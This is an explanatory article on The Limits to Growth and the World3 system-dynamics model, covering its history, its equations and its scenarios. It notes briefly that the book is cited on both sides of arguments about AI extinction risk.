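# The Limits to Growth, the World3 model and their use as a precedent in arguments about AI risk

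## The 1972 report and the method behind it

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) as a report to the Club of Rome, an international association of scientists, economists and industrialists. They used World3, a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution, to study how growth might end. They concluded that, unless people changed course, it would probably end in a steep decline within a hundred years. The book comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because it is perhaps the best-known modern case of researchers who pointed to exponential curves and warned the world of disaster.

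In these arguments, AI risk means the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or that people permanently lose control over their future, rather than harms such as lost jobs, fraud and biased decisions. Both sides of the debate cite *The Limits to Growth*. Critics of AI risk say it predicted a collapse that did not come, and that warnings about AI will fail the same way. People who worry about AI cite the mechanism it describes, in which growth compounds, warning signs arrive late, and society reacts only after it has passed the point of safety. Whether either use is fair depends on what its four authors claimed and how they reached their conclusions.

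### The Club of Rome and the MIT team

In April 1968 thirty people from ten countries met at the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome to discuss the present and future predicament of mankind. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager with ties to Fiat and Olivetti, had brought them together. The Club of Rome grew out of that meeting, and by 1972 it had about seventy members of twenty-five nationalities, none of whom held public office. The members believed that poverty, pollution, urban sprawl, inflation and other problems were all connected, which they called the "world problematique", and that governments failed to deal with these problems because they treated each one separately.

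The Club had no method for its problem, so at a meeting in Bern in the summer of 1970, members asked Jay Forrester, an MIT professor, whether his technique could help. According to Kleiner's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*, Forrester was the engineer who had invented the addressing system for digital computer memory. His technique, system dynamics, represents a system as stocks, the flows that fill and drain them, and the feedback loops and delays between them. He had already applied it to the management of companies and then of cities. He told the Club that it would work for the world too, and according to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, he drafted a first model, WORLD1, on the plane home. A refined version, World2, was ready when Club members came to MIT, and he published it in 1971 in *World Dynamics*.

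Hayes (2012) writes that the Club offered to sponsor Forrester's work, but he preferred to carry on independently. Dennis Meadows, Forrester's colleague and former student, then assembled a team for the Club's project. The team built World3 using Forrester's model, World2, as its prototype. Eduard Pestel, a Club member from the Technical University of Hannover, secured a $200,000 grant for the project from the Volkswagen Foundation in July 1970, according to a history by the Club of Rome (2026).

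Seventeen people from six countries worked on the project. Dennis Meadows directed it, Donella Meadows worked on population, Randers on pollution and Behrens on resources. These four wrote the book as a short, non-technical account and left the full set of equations to a separate technical report. They called the model "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished" but published it anyway, arguing that people rely on models of the world, if only mental ones, to make decisions every day that will shape conditions for decades. A written model at least lets other people inspect and criticize each assumption.

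### What the authors concluded

Meadows and colleagues put their findings into three conclusions near the front of the book. In paraphrase:

1. If the present growth trends in population, industrialisation, pollution, food production and resource depletion continue unchanged, the world will reach the limits to growth at some point in the next hundred years. The most probable result is a rather sudden decline, which nobody will be able to control, in both population and industrial capacity.
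2. People can alter these trends and set up a stable state, ecological and economic, that lasts far into the future and meets everyone's basic material needs.
3. The sooner people start working towards that stable state, the better their chances of reaching it.

The hundred years run to 2072. Summaries sometimes give a shorter span. The Environment & Society Portal's *Publication of The Limits to Growth*, for instance, says the thesis was that conditions would worsen dramatically within forty to fifty years, so the prediction could be checked between 2012 and 2022. Both spans could be right, since conditions might get much worse well before 2072, but only the hundred years appear in the report's conclusions.

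The first conclusion also begins with "if" and is a warning that harm will follow unless something changes. The Club's executive committee similarly wrote, in its commentary at the back of the book, that it wanted to warn of possible crises early enough for governments and the public to prevent them, and that it had not intended a piece of futurology.

*The Limits to Growth* says that none of its computer runs is a prediction, and its graphs omit the vertical scales so that nobody will read exact values from them. It illustrates the point with a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down, turn and fall, but calculating how high it will go or when it will land takes far better information about the ball, the wind and the throw. The book claims the first kind of knowledge about the world system's "behaviour mode", meaning whether its variables tend to grow, level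 off, oscillate or collapse.

That disclaimer does not cover the mode itself, about which *The Limits to Growth* is quite definite. It says that, assuming no major change in the present system, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within ...". It is therefore fair to hold the book to its claim that growth must end within a century without a major change, but not to its population figure for a given year.

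### Publication, sales and updates

The Club presented the findings in Moscow and Rio de Janeiro in the summer of 1971 and sent a draft to about forty readers, most of them its own members. The public launch followed in Washington in March 1972, with a symposium that Dennis Meadows led. Randers remembers the reception there as mainly negative, "even savagely critical". In the Club of Rome interview *Jorgen Randers*, he says this hostility made the book famous, because people wondered what scientists at MIT could have said to provoke such anger. A Dutch edition came out within two months and sold hundreds of thousands of copies in a few weeks. According to the Club of Rome's history, however, the book became a sensation at the United Nations conference in Stockholm later that year.

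According to the Club of Rome's history, *The Limits to Growth* sold hundreds of thousands of copies within months and has since appeared in more than 30 languages. Randers counts 36 translations, and estimates of total sales run as high as 30 million copies. Even the early sales were unusually high for a book about a simulation, and they help explain why people with no interest in system dynamics still remember that someone once forecast the end of growth.

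*Beyond the Limits* (1992) and *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004), both by some of the original authors, use newer data and revised versions of World3. Two of those authors, Dennis Meadows and Randers, also contributed to the Club of Rome's fiftieth-anniversary retrospective, *Limits and Beyond* (2022). Because there are several versions of the model and several sets of scenarios, a claim about what "the report" forecast needs to include the date of the edition.

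### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

*The Limits to Growth* warns in its first conclusion of a sudden decline, rather than the gradual levelling off one might expect as growth nears the limits of a finite planet. It bases this on system dynamics, which starts from the idea that the structure of a system, including its circular and sometimes delayed relationships, often matters as much to its behaviour as the individual parts do.

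A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as the balance in a bank account. (The 1972 authors call stocks "levels".) A flow is a rate that raises or lowers a stock over time. Deposits and interest flow into the account, and withdrawals flow out. The rule that connects them is bookkeeping:

balance next year = balance this year + inflows − outflows

Population is also a stock, with births as its inflow and deaths as its outflow. Industrial capital is another, made up of the world's factories and machines. Investment increases it and wear reduces it.

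A feedback loop exists when a stock affects its own flows. In a reinforcing loop (called a "positive feedback loop" in *The Limits to Growth*), the effect amplifies change. The book gives the example of $100 deposited at a constant 7 percent interest. The deposit earns $7.00 in the first year, $7.49 in the second, and just over $8 in the third, because each year's interest is added to the balance. This is exponential growth, an increase by a constant percentage in each period. Linear growth is an increase by a constant amount, as when a miser puts $10 under his mattress every year.

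The difference between linear and exponential growth is small over a few years but very large over a century. If $100 earns a flat $7 a year, it grows to $800 after a hundred years, but at 7 percent compound interest it grows to about $87,000.

The most convenient measure of exponential growth is the doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction *r* each year, then after *T* years it has multiplied by (1 + *r*)^*T*. Setting that equal to 2 gives *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*), which for small rates is close to 0.7 / *r*. The book therefore approximates the doubling time by dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent. Money earning 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years, and at 2 percent it takes 35. World population in 1650 was about half a billion and grew at 0.3 percent a year, a doubling time of nearly 250 years. By 1970 it was 3.6 billion and grew at 2.1 percent, a doubling time of 33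 years. World industrial output grew faster, at 7 percent a year between 1963 and 1968.

*The Limits to Growth* uses a French children's riddle to show why exponential growth is dangerous near a limit. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond completely in 30 days. Its owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond, which happens on the twenty-ninth day and leaves him one day to act. On the twenty-fifth day the lily still covers only about 3 percent of the water, and few owners would worry. A pond twice the size would give him only one more day.

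Other loops limit the growth of lilies and populations. A balancing loop (a "negative feedback loop" in the book) counteracts change. The standard example is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets warm enough. Deaths form a balancing loop in a population. If 5 percent of people die each year and nobody is born, a population of 10,000 loses 500 people in the first year and 475 in the second, because fewer people remain to die. Real populations have both a birth loop and a death loop, and they grow or shrink depending on which is stronger. The Limits to Growth attributes the rapid population growth of the twentieth century to medicine, public health and better food supply, which cut death rates around the world while birth rates fell only slightly.

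With balancing loops alone, a system could still settle gently at its limit. It can overshoot when there is a delay between a cause and its effect, or between a problem and the response to it. For example, a man in a shower with a slow tap finds the water cold and turns up the heat. Nothing happens for twenty seconds, so he turns it up again, and by the time the hot water arrives he has turned the tap much too far. He acts as a balancing loop, comparing the temperature with the one he wants and correcting the difference, but he overcorrects because his information is out of date.

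The Limits to Growth gives a more serious example in DDT, a pesticide then used worldwide at about 100,000 tons a year. DDT evaporates, travels through the air, falls into the sea, and passes from plankton to fish and from fish to people, with a lag at each step. Randers and Dennis Meadows simulated what would happen if the world began to cut its use in 1970 and reached zero in 2000. The level of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years after use began to fall, and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. Because of these lags, if people wait to see harm from such a substance before controlling it, more harm will follow even after they act.

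A delay does little damage when things change slowly. If a quantity doubles every *T* years and the response to it takes *d* years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) before the response takes effect, supposing that nothing else slows it. *The Limits to Growth* gives twenty years as the upper end of the delay for the effects of some carcinogens. Over twenty years, a quantity growing at the population growth rate of 1650 rises by about 6 percent, while one growing at the industrial growth rate of the 1960s quadruples. The report compares this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which the driver can manage only by slowing down.

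Overshoot is growth past a level that the system can sustain, because the signal or the response comes late. It need not end badly. A bather who scalds himself can turn the tap back and find the right temperature after a few tries, because his mistake did not damage the boiler. Deer on a range without predators, however, may multiply until they overgraze it and the soil erodes, and the land can then feed fewer deer than before. When overshoot damages what growth depends on, a steep fall can follow, which *The Limits to Growth* calls collapse. In World3, the word refers to a sharp drop in population and industrial output, not human extinction.

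## How the World3 model produces growth, overshoot and decline

World3 has twelve stocks, which a computer updates step by step from 1900 to 2100. The MIT team wrote rules for the flows, and both the growth and the decline result from those rules, not from a collapse written into the program. The reliability of the 1972 warning therefore depends on the rules, which the team published in 1974 in a technical volume, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*. WorldDynamics, an open-source version of the model, lists the equations and tables from that volume. Wolfram's *Scenario_1*, a version for commercial simulation software, lists the constants of the 2004 edition. Hayes, who translated the program into JavaScript, writes in American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) that the model changed only subtly between editions, so the 1974 tables and the 2004 constants can be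 used together in a worked example.

### Five sectors, twelve stocks

The stocks belong to five sectors (dollar amounts are in 1970s prices):

| Sector | Stocks | Value in 1900 | What adds to them | What reduces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People aged 0–14, 15–44, 45–64, and 65 or over | 650, 700, 190 and 60 million | Births, ageing | Deaths, ageing |
| Capital | Industrial capital; service capital | $210 billion; $144 billion | Investment | Wear |
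| Agriculture | Arable land; potentially arable land; urban and industrial land; land fertility | 0.9 billion, 2.3 billion and 8.2 million hectares; 600 kg per hectare a year | Clearing, construction, recovery of the soil | Erosion, construction, pollution |
| Nonrenewable resources | One stock for all ores and fuels | 1 trillion units | Nothing | Use |
| Persistent pollution | One stock for all long-lasting pollutants | 25 million units | Arrival of past emissions | Absorption by the environment |

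The sectors affect one another mainly through industrial output, meaning everything that factories make in a year. People consume 43 percent of it. Part of the rest goes to farming, as machinery, fertilizer and newly cleared land, and part goes to services such as schools and hospitals. These two shares rise when food or services per person fall short of what people at that level of income would expect. Whatever remains goes into new factories.

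Industrial output per person also determines how fast people use up resources. Each person uses 2.6 units a year at $400 a head and 5.4 units at $800, and never more than 7. Each unit of resource used creates 0.02 units of persistent pollution, and farm chemicals add more.

Food production depends on the area of arable land and its yield. Yield is the fertility of the soil times a multiplier for machinery and fertilizer, which have steeply diminishing returns. The first $40 of inputs per hectare triple the yield, while raising spending from $960 to $1,000 adds about 2 percent. Farmers can also clear more land, but they clear the best land first, so the cost per hectare rises from $300 when 70 percent of the world's potential farmland is unused to $7,400 when only 10 percent is.

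Forrester's World2 lumped all people into a single stock, as Wolfram notes. World3's four age groups make a difference because only people aged 15 to 44 have children:

births per year = children per woman × (people aged 15–44 ÷ 2) ÷ 30

In World3, the number of children couples want depends on income and on how long they expect children to live, and both influences take effect with a lag of 20 years. Couples who believe life expectancy is 30 years have 1.4 times as many children as they otherwise would, to make up for expected deaths, and they continue to do so for a while after life expectancy has risen. Because death rates respond much sooner, the model reproduces the population boom of the twentieth century.

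*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) attributes World3's exponential growth to two reinforcing loops. One is the birth loop, which takes 15 to 30 years to work. In the other, more industrial capital allows more investment, which builds more capital. The limits on growth come from the model's other sectors.

Besides its twelve stocks, World3 has five equations that average a quantity over the past few years or decades, and four delays that each pass a quantity through three stages. These add 17 variables, so 29 numbers describe the state of the simulated world at any moment. That is why nobody works out the whole model's behaviour by hand, although this is possible for one part at a time.

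### Table functions

Bookkeeping constrains the stocks tightly, but it does not determine how much a lack of food shortens lives, or how much harder mining gets as the richest ores run out. For each relationship like these, the modellers drew a curve by hand, using what evidence they had, and stored a few points from it. These stored curves are called table functions in system dynamics.

The most important table gives the share of industrial capital that society must devote to obtaining resources, depending on how much of the original stock is left. Its eleven values, for 0 to 100 percent left in steps of 10, are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, and then 0.05 five times. According to WorldDynamics' *Source code documentation*, the program draws a straight line between neighboring points and keeps the end value outside the range. With 35 percent of the resource left, the share is 0.35, halfway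 between 0.5 and 0.2.

On this curve, the share of industrial capital needed to obtain resources stays constant while the world uses up the first 40 percent of them. The share then doubles as the remaining stock falls from 60 to 50 percent, doubles again by 40 percent, and rises from a fifth to a half between 40 and 30 percent. Drawing the curve this way assumes that scarcity will give little warning.

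Hayes counts about 150 equations in World3, of which only 12 are for stocks and 21 for flows. The rest are auxiliary equations, and many of them rely on tables. The model contains more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, and no conservation law fixes them. The modellers also had to choose how to combine the tables. Life expectancy, for example, is a product:

life expectancy = 28 years × food × health services × pollution × crowding

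Each factor on the right comes from a table. In a world with twice the subsistence level of food (a factor of 1.2), $60 of health services per person (1.8 on the table for the model's later years), and neutral values for the other two, people live about 60 years. If food falls to half of subsistence, its factor drops to 0.5 and lowers the whole product, however good the health services are. If the modellers had added the effects instead, good health care could have made up for some of the hunger. As Hayes points out, neither multiplying nor adding is obviously wrong, and the model contains many such choices.

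A tutorial for WorldDynamics reproduces a variant from the 1974 volume by replacing the table that sets farming's share of industrial output. In the original table, farming gets 40 percent of output when there is no food and 10 percent when food per person matches what people expect. The variant starts at 50 percent and still gives 10 percent when food meets expectations, so society reacts more strongly to hunger. Changing these few numbers alters how much investment is left for industry in every year of shortage.

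### Why industrial capital stops growing

The industrial core of the model needs only two equations. Let *K* be industrial capital and *f* the share of it that society uses to obtain resources. The capital-output ratio, *v*, is the number of dollars of capital it takes to make one dollar of output a year, *s* is the share of output that goes back into industry, and *L* is the average life of capital in years. Then:

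output = *K* × (1 − *f*) ÷ *v*

yearly change in *K* = *s* × output − *K* ÷ *L*

(In the full model, output also has a factor for labour shortages, which equals 1 as long as there are enough workers.) Putting the first equation into the second and dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital:

growth rate = *s* × (1 − *f*) ÷ *v* − 1 ÷ *L*

In the 2004 edition, the capital-output ratio *v* is 3 years and the average lifetime of industrial capital *L* is 14 years. If 35 percent of output is reinvested in industry and 5 percent of capital is used to obtain resources, new investment each year equals 0.35 × 0.95 ÷ 3, or 11.1 percent of existing capital. Wear removes 1 ÷ 14, or 7.1 percent, so capital grows at 3.9 percent a year and doubles in about 18 years.

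As *f*, the share of capital used to obtain resources, rises, wear stays at 7.1 percent of capital a year but investment shrinks. Growth stops when the two are equal, at 1 − *f* = 3 ÷ (14 × 0.35) = 0.61, which makes *f* about 39 percent. On the extraction curve, that happens when 34 percent of the original resource is left.

| Resource left | Share of capital used to obtain resources | Yearly output per $100 of capital | Growth of capital per year |
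|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | $31.7 | +3.9% |
| 50% | 10% | $30.0 | +3.4% |
| 40% | 20% | $26.7 | +2.2% |
| 34% | 39% | $20.4 | 0 |
| 30% | 50% | $16.7 | −1.3% |
| 20% | 70% | $10.0 | −3.6% |
| 10% | 90% | $3.3 | −6.0% |

Industry in World3 starts to decline with a third of its resources still in the ground. Extracting the remaining resources takes so much of the existing capital that the rest cannot produce enough new capital to replace what wears out. The loop that drove growth then reverses, because less capital means less output, less investment, and then less capital again.

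Six billion people with $400 of industrial output each would use 15.6 billion units of resources a year, enough to use up a tenth of the original stock in a little over six years. In the table, capital goes from healthy growth to decline in that time, as the stock falls from 40 to 30 percent of its original size. Output starts to fall before capital because each factory yields less for final use as *f* rises. At this rate of use, output peaks at about the 40 percent mark, some four years before capital.

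In the full model *s* is not fixed at 0.35, because industry gets what the other uses leave. When food and services per person are at the expected level, farming and services take 10 percent each, consumption takes 43 percent, and industry gets the remaining 37 percent. Capital then grows at 4.6 percent a year and stops growing with 33 percent of the resource left, nearly the same result as with *s* fixed. If food per person falls to half the expected level, farming's share doubles to 20 percent, industry's share falls to 27 percent, and capital stops growing with 40 percent of the resource left. If services per person also fall to half the expected level, industry's share falls to 17 percent and capital shrinks by 1.8 percent a year even when resources are easy to obtain. A food crisis can therefore start an industrial decline on its own, and a resource crisis at the same time makes the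 decline worse.

Thissen (1978), in *Investigations into the World3 Model*, studied the subsystems one by one and then the model as a whole. He found that capital and resources have the most influence on the model's behavior, and that the other sectors follow their pattern of growth and then decline. This makes the extraction curve one of the most important assumptions in World3. Wolfram also lists a second, more optimistic curve, which is switched off in the basic scenario. It keeps the share of capital needed for extraction at 5 percent until 30 percent of the resource is left, and the share reaches 20 percent only when 10 percent is left. With the same constants as before, capital then keeps growing until about 8 percent of the resource remains.

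If resource use kept growing at 3.9 percent a year, the share of resources left would fall from 34 percent to 8 percent in about eight years. The optimistic curve would therefore delay the peak by less than a decade, and the fall afterwards would be steeper because so little would be left. A much later peak would require a resource stock many times larger, or much lower resource use per dollar of output.

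The two equations also have weaknesses unrelated to the table. The capital-output ratio stays at 3 years however much capital the world builds, so there are no diminishing returns, and any technology that made factories more productive would have to be added from outside the model. Ten years after the book, Donella Meadows listed the constant ratio, and the rule that investment gets whatever output is left over, among the assumptions she found most dubious.

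### The pollution path

If resources do not stop growth, pollution can, and most of the harm in this part of the model comes from a delay. Pollution from industry and farming passes gradually through three stages, taking 20 years on average, before it enters the stock that harms people and crops. This delay represents the kind of lag the team found with DDT.

While emissions are growing, the 20-year delay means that less pollution arrives each year than the world generates. If emissions grow at a steady rate *g*, the amount that arrives each year is the amount generated that year divided by (1 + *g* × 20 ÷ 3)³. With *g* at 3.9 percent, the divisor is 2.0, so half as much pollution arrives as is generated. If emissions were then held constant, the amount arriving each year would still double over the following decades.

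The environment absorbs pollution, but it does so more slowly as pollution builds up. The stock is measured by an index that equals 1 at the 1970 level. At an index of 1, half of a given amount of pollution disappears in 1.5 years. At 26 this takes 3 years, and at 101 it takes 7.5. Over the range of the table, the total absorbed each year works out as:

absorption (relative to 1970) = 25 × index ÷ (24 + index)

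This expression rises towards 25 but never reaches it. If pollution arrives at ten times the 1970 rate of absorption, the index settles at 16. At twenty times that rate it settles at 96, so doubling the inflow multiplies the pollution by six. At more than twenty-five times, the index no longer settles in that range and keeps climbing. Hayes reports that when he doubled the initial resources, the higher industrial output led to runaway pollution, which stopped growth a few decades later than in the standard run.

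In World3, pollution harms people mainly by reducing food production. At an index of 10, it directly cuts life expectancy by only 1 percent but destroys 10 percent of soil fertility every year. At an index of 20, it destroys 30 percent. Soil recovers naturally, and does so faster when farmers spend more on looking after it. In equilibrium at an index of 10, soil keeps 77 percent of its natural fertility if food is at twice the subsistence level, 56 percent at subsistence and 43 percent at half of subsistence, because hungry societies spend less on the soil and more on the next harvest. The lost fertility causes more hunger, which further reduces care for the soil. Thissen similarly concluded from an equilibrium analysis that pollution's damage to food production is the main factor setting the highest level at which the model can hold steady.

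The constants in this part are uncertain. When Nebel and colleagues fitted the 2004 edition to recent data, the pollution delay and the life of industrial capital were among the parameters that had to change most. The length of the delay affects how far pollution overshoots, but the direction of the argument does not depend on it being exactly 20 years.

### What it takes to overshoot, and to collapse

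Four conditions together produce collapse in World3. Growth, a limit and a late signal or response lead to overshoot. Damage to the limit itself, as with the overgrazing deer, then turns overshoot into collapse. None of these conditions has to involve ore or soil, so people also apply them to other kinds of growth, including AI.

An example with invented numbers shows what each condition does. Suppose that the load on the environment starts at 50 and grows by 4 percent a year, and that the limit the environment can bear starts at 100. People see the load as it was twenty years earlier. When they see it reach 100, they start cutting it by 4 percent a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, they see the load without delay from then on and stop cutting once it is back within the limit. While the load is above the limit, the limit falls by 2 percent a year.

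| Case | Highest load | Where the load ends up |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 219 | 21 |
| No damage to the limit | 219 | 100 |
| No delay | 100 | 100 |
| No growth | 50 | 50 |
| No limit | None | Grows without end |
| Delay of 10 years instead of 20 | 148 | 46 |
| Growth of 2 percent instead of 4 | 149 | 30 |

With all four conditions, the load has reached 219 by the time people respond, and the limit has fallen to 67. They need another 58 years to bring the load down to the limit, which keeps falling in the meantime. The two meet at 21, a fifth of what the environment could bear at the start. The last two rows have almost the same peak, but the shorter delay gives a better result because the damage has less time to build up.

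World3 has switches for stopping growth, but the 2004 list of constants sets them all to the year 4000, so they never operate in the basic scenario. One switch makes births equal deaths from its set date. Another holds industrial output per person near a target of $400. Consumption takes 43 percent of industrial output when output per person is at the target and 73 percent when it is a fifth above, which leaves so little for investment that capital shrinks and output falls back towards the target. Stopping growth prevents the overshoot, but a constant population with constant output still uses up nonrenewable resources, so a lasting balance also requires a large fall in the resources used per dollar of output.

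Removing one limit does little because growth then runs into another, as the case of doubled resources shows. Removing the delay between emissions and their effects works well for pollution, because society could then hold the pollution index at any level it chose. But a prompt signal is no use if the response is slow. Factories last 14 years, children who are already alive will have children of their own, and in the 2004 edition new technology takes 20 years to develop.

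For nonrenewable resources, removing the delay does not prevent the decline. If the extraction cost had risen in a straight line from the first unit used, instead of staying flat for the first 40 percent, capital growth would have slowed from the beginning. It would have stopped with 64 percent of the resource left, at a much lower level of output. The peak would have been earlier and gentler, and people would have had decades of rising costs to react to. But without recycling or substitutes, the world cannot use a nonrenewable stock forever at any rate above zero.

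What happens without the fourth condition, damage to the limit, is clearest in a much smaller model from ecology. Wang and Zhi (2025), in *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, propose it as an alternative to World3, and treat the economy *E* as a predator that feeds on the environment *V*:

rate of change of *E* = *E* × (−*a* + *b* × *V*)

rate of change of *V* = *V* × (*c* − *d* × *E*)

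All four constants are positive. The economy shrinks without the environment, and the environment grows when there is no economy to deplete it. When *E* grows too large, *V* falls, then *E* falls, and then *V* recovers and the cycle begins again. The system overshoots repeatedly but never collapses permanently, because the environment that limits the economy always recovers. Wang and Zhi acknowledge that they let the environment grow exponentially only for mathematical convenience, and a real one would level off.

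World3 has both kinds of limit. Its soil can recover within 2 to 20 years, depending on how well farmers look after it, and the environment keeps absorbing pollution after emissions fall. But intensive farming wears land out permanently. At five times the natural yield, a hectare lasts 55 years instead of 1,000, and it can be replaced only by clearing new land. The stocks of uncleared land and nonrenewable resources have no inflow in the equations, so they can only fall, and a world that depends on them cannot return to its earlier peak.

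## What the scenarios and resource tables said

The 1972 book gives the results of twelve World3 runs, which differ only in what Meadows and colleagues assumed about resources, technology and policy. The chapter before the runs has a table of how many years the known reserves of nineteen minerals and fuels would last. World3 does not use that table, but many readers took it for the report's forecast. Dartmouth College Library has put a scan of the first edition online.

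### The standard run and doubled resources

For its standard run, The Limits to Growth assumes that human values will not change much and that the world's population and economy will go on working as they had for the previous hundred years. The simulated world follows known history up to 1970, with the population growing from 1.6 to 3.5 billion. In 1970 about 95 percent of the original resources remain, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use.

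Scarce resources then end the growth. Mining takes up more and more capital, as in the worked example above, until investment no longer replaces the capital that wears out. Farming and services decline along with industry, because they have come to depend on it for fertilizer, pesticides, hospital equipment and above all energy. Population keeps rising for a while, since the world has many young people and habits about family size change slowly. It falls once hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

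*The Limits to Growth* gives no dates for the peaks. It calls the exact timing "not meaningful" and says only that growth stops well before 2100, but its numbers allow a rough estimate. In the worked example, industrial output peaked when about 40 percent of the resource remained. Going from 95 percent in 1970 to 40 percent uses up about 145 years' worth of the resource at the 1970 rate. If use grows by 4 percent a year, that takes 48 years, which puts the peak of industrial output around 2018. Growth of 5 percent would move it to 2012, and growth of 3 percent to 2026. Population would peak some time later.

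In a second run, The Limits to Growth doubles the resource stock of 1900 and changes nothing else. Industry grows larger and releases more pollution than the environment can absorb. Pollution rises sharply, the death rate rises at once, and food production falls. By the same estimate, doubling the stock delays the resource peak by only 16 years at 4 percent growth, and the doubled stock is also severely depleted by the end of the run.

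*The Limits to Growth* argues that growth would probably end even sooner in the real world than in the model, because the model uses the most optimistic estimate wherever the right value was uncertain and leaves out wars and epidemics. This is only half convincing, because the standard run also leaves out changes that could prolong growth, such as more recycling and stricter pollution control, which appear only in later runs.

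### Adding technology

Meadows and colleagues expected readers to answer that technology would remove the limits, so they added technologies to the model, mostly from 1975 onwards.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| "Unlimited" resources: the stock doubles, and recycling cuts the new resources needed per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| "Unlimited" resources, and pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter | Lack of food |
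| The same, with farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| The same, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Lack of food, a decade or two later |
| All of these together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution at once |

Growth ends before 2100 in all of these runs. The first assumes that cheap nuclear energy lets people mine the seabed and very poor ores. *The Limits to Growth* treats this assumption as more optimistic than realistic, and quotes the geologist Thomas Lovering, who pointed out that ordinary granite leaves at least 2,000 units of waste for each unit of metal, however cheap the energy. The run has no resource shortages. Output, food and services rise slightly higher than with doubled resources alone. Population peaks at about the same level but falls more suddenly and ends lower.

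*The Limits to Growth* also expressed doubt that the world could cut pollution by more than three quarters, because the last part costs the most to remove. At one beet sugar plant, removing the first 30 percent of organic waste cost less than $1 a pound, but at 95 percent each further pound cost $60. In the scenario with pollution under control, the limit is land. Yields rise to as much as seven times their 1900 average, but cities and erosion take fields out of use, and eventually no new land remains. Food per person drops, so society moves industrial output into farming, which leaves less for new factories. Deaths increase when food falls to the subsistence level.

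Doubling crop yields solves the food problem but brings back the pollution problem. Industrial output per person briefly comes close to the 1970 level of the United States. By then industry produces four times as much as before, which cancels the cut in pollution per unit. Cutting pollution per unit to a quarter offsets two doublings of output, which take about 20 years at 7 percent annual growth or 35 years at 4 percent.

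Perfect birth control does less than one might expect because it prevents only unwanted births, and couples go on wanting many children for a long time. Combined with the other technologies, it holds the population constant for a while, at an average income close to that of the United States in 1970. Then overused land erodes, the prosperous population runs down its resources, and pollution, which had dropped, rises again.

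These runs all treat a technology as a single step that multiplies or divides some quantity by a fixed factor. Exponential growth uses up any such gain in a fixed number of doublings. A technology that improved by a few percent every year would not run out in this way, so the result depends heavily on the choice to represent progress as a single step.

### The stabilized world, and the same policies in 2000

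The remaining runs limit growth itself. Meadows and colleagues admitted that ranking one run above another involves the modeller's values. They said they wanted a world that lasts without sudden collapse and meets everyone's basic material needs.

Stopping population growth alone does not prevent collapse. In one run, births equal deaths from 1975 onward, but industrial capital keeps growing and income per person rises very fast until resource depletion brings industry down. Holding capital constant while population rises also fails. If population stops growing in 1975 and capital in 1985, the severe collapse disappears. The world keeps a fairly high standard of living for a time, but it still uses up its resources, and output slowly declines even though the number of factories stays the same.

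In World3, a lasting balance required combining limits on growth with technology and different priorities. In this scenario, births equal deaths from 1975, and industry cuts its resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter. People want more services and fewer manufactured goods. Capital goes to producing food for everyone, even where this is unprofitable, and to protecting the soil. Factories and machines last longer. Industrial capital grows until 1990, after which investment only replaces what wears out.

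In this run population levels off slightly above its size in the early 1970s. People live almost 70 years on average and have more than twice as much food as the 1970 average. Income averages $1,800 a head, three times the world average at the time and about equal to Europe's. The world still depletes its resources, but so slowly that industry has time to adapt. *The Limits to Growth* presents these levels as physically possible "under the most optimistic assumptions", and says that the model cannot show how to reach them.

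Nobody can make births equal deaths overnight, so *The Limits to Growth* also includes a less strict run. In it, couples have perfect birth control and want two children on average, and the economy aims to keep industrial output per person near its 1975 level. Population grows much larger before it settles, because of delays in its age structure. Each person therefore has less than in the previous run, though still more than the world average of the early 1970s.

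The last run starts these softer policies in 2000 instead of 1975. Population and industrial output per person rise much higher, pollution builds up further, and resources end up severely depleted. During the 25 years of delay, the world uses about as much of its resources as it would have used in the 125 years from 1975 to 2100 under the earlier start. The report's third conclusion, that an early start improves the chances of success, rests largely on this comparison. The comparison is more useful than any date for a peak, because the two runs share the same uncertain numbers and differ only in when people act.

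### How far the authors called the runs predictions

Meadows and colleagues tried to work out how the world system tends to behave, which they called prediction "only in the most limited sense of the word". They wrote that they could not forecast the population of the United States, the national product of Brazil or the world's food production in 2015. They trusted the falling parts of the curves least. People in the model keep the habits and values of a growing world even while income and population shrink, but Meadows and colleagues expected real people to change. They therefore said that each graph is valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins.

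The book's first conclusion is much stronger. In it, Meadows and colleagues call a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" the "most probable result" of present trends. This is a claim about the real world, and it concerns the part of the curves that they did not think valid. Later in the book, they allow that a real collapse might be gradual or come at different times in different places.

The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because the conclusion is conditional and "most probable" is weaker than certain. But World3 contains no probabilities. The Limits to Growth expected a decline because the model overshot and collapsed in every run where growth continued unchecked, and because even fairly large changes to the numbers usually altered the timing but not the pattern. These results show a good deal about the model's structure, but they are evidence about the world only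 to the extent that the world has the same structure.

### The reserve table

The table in chapter 2 uses figures from the US Bureau of Mines for 1970. It first gives a static index, the number of years that known reserves would last if people kept using them at the current rate:

*s* = known reserves ÷ yearly use

Chromium reserves of 775 million tons, divided by yearly use of 1.85 million tons, give a static index of about 420 years. This index assumes constant use, but the Bureau expected use of every resource in the table to grow. *The Limits to Growth* therefore added an exponential index, which assumes that use keeps growing at the average projected rate *r*.

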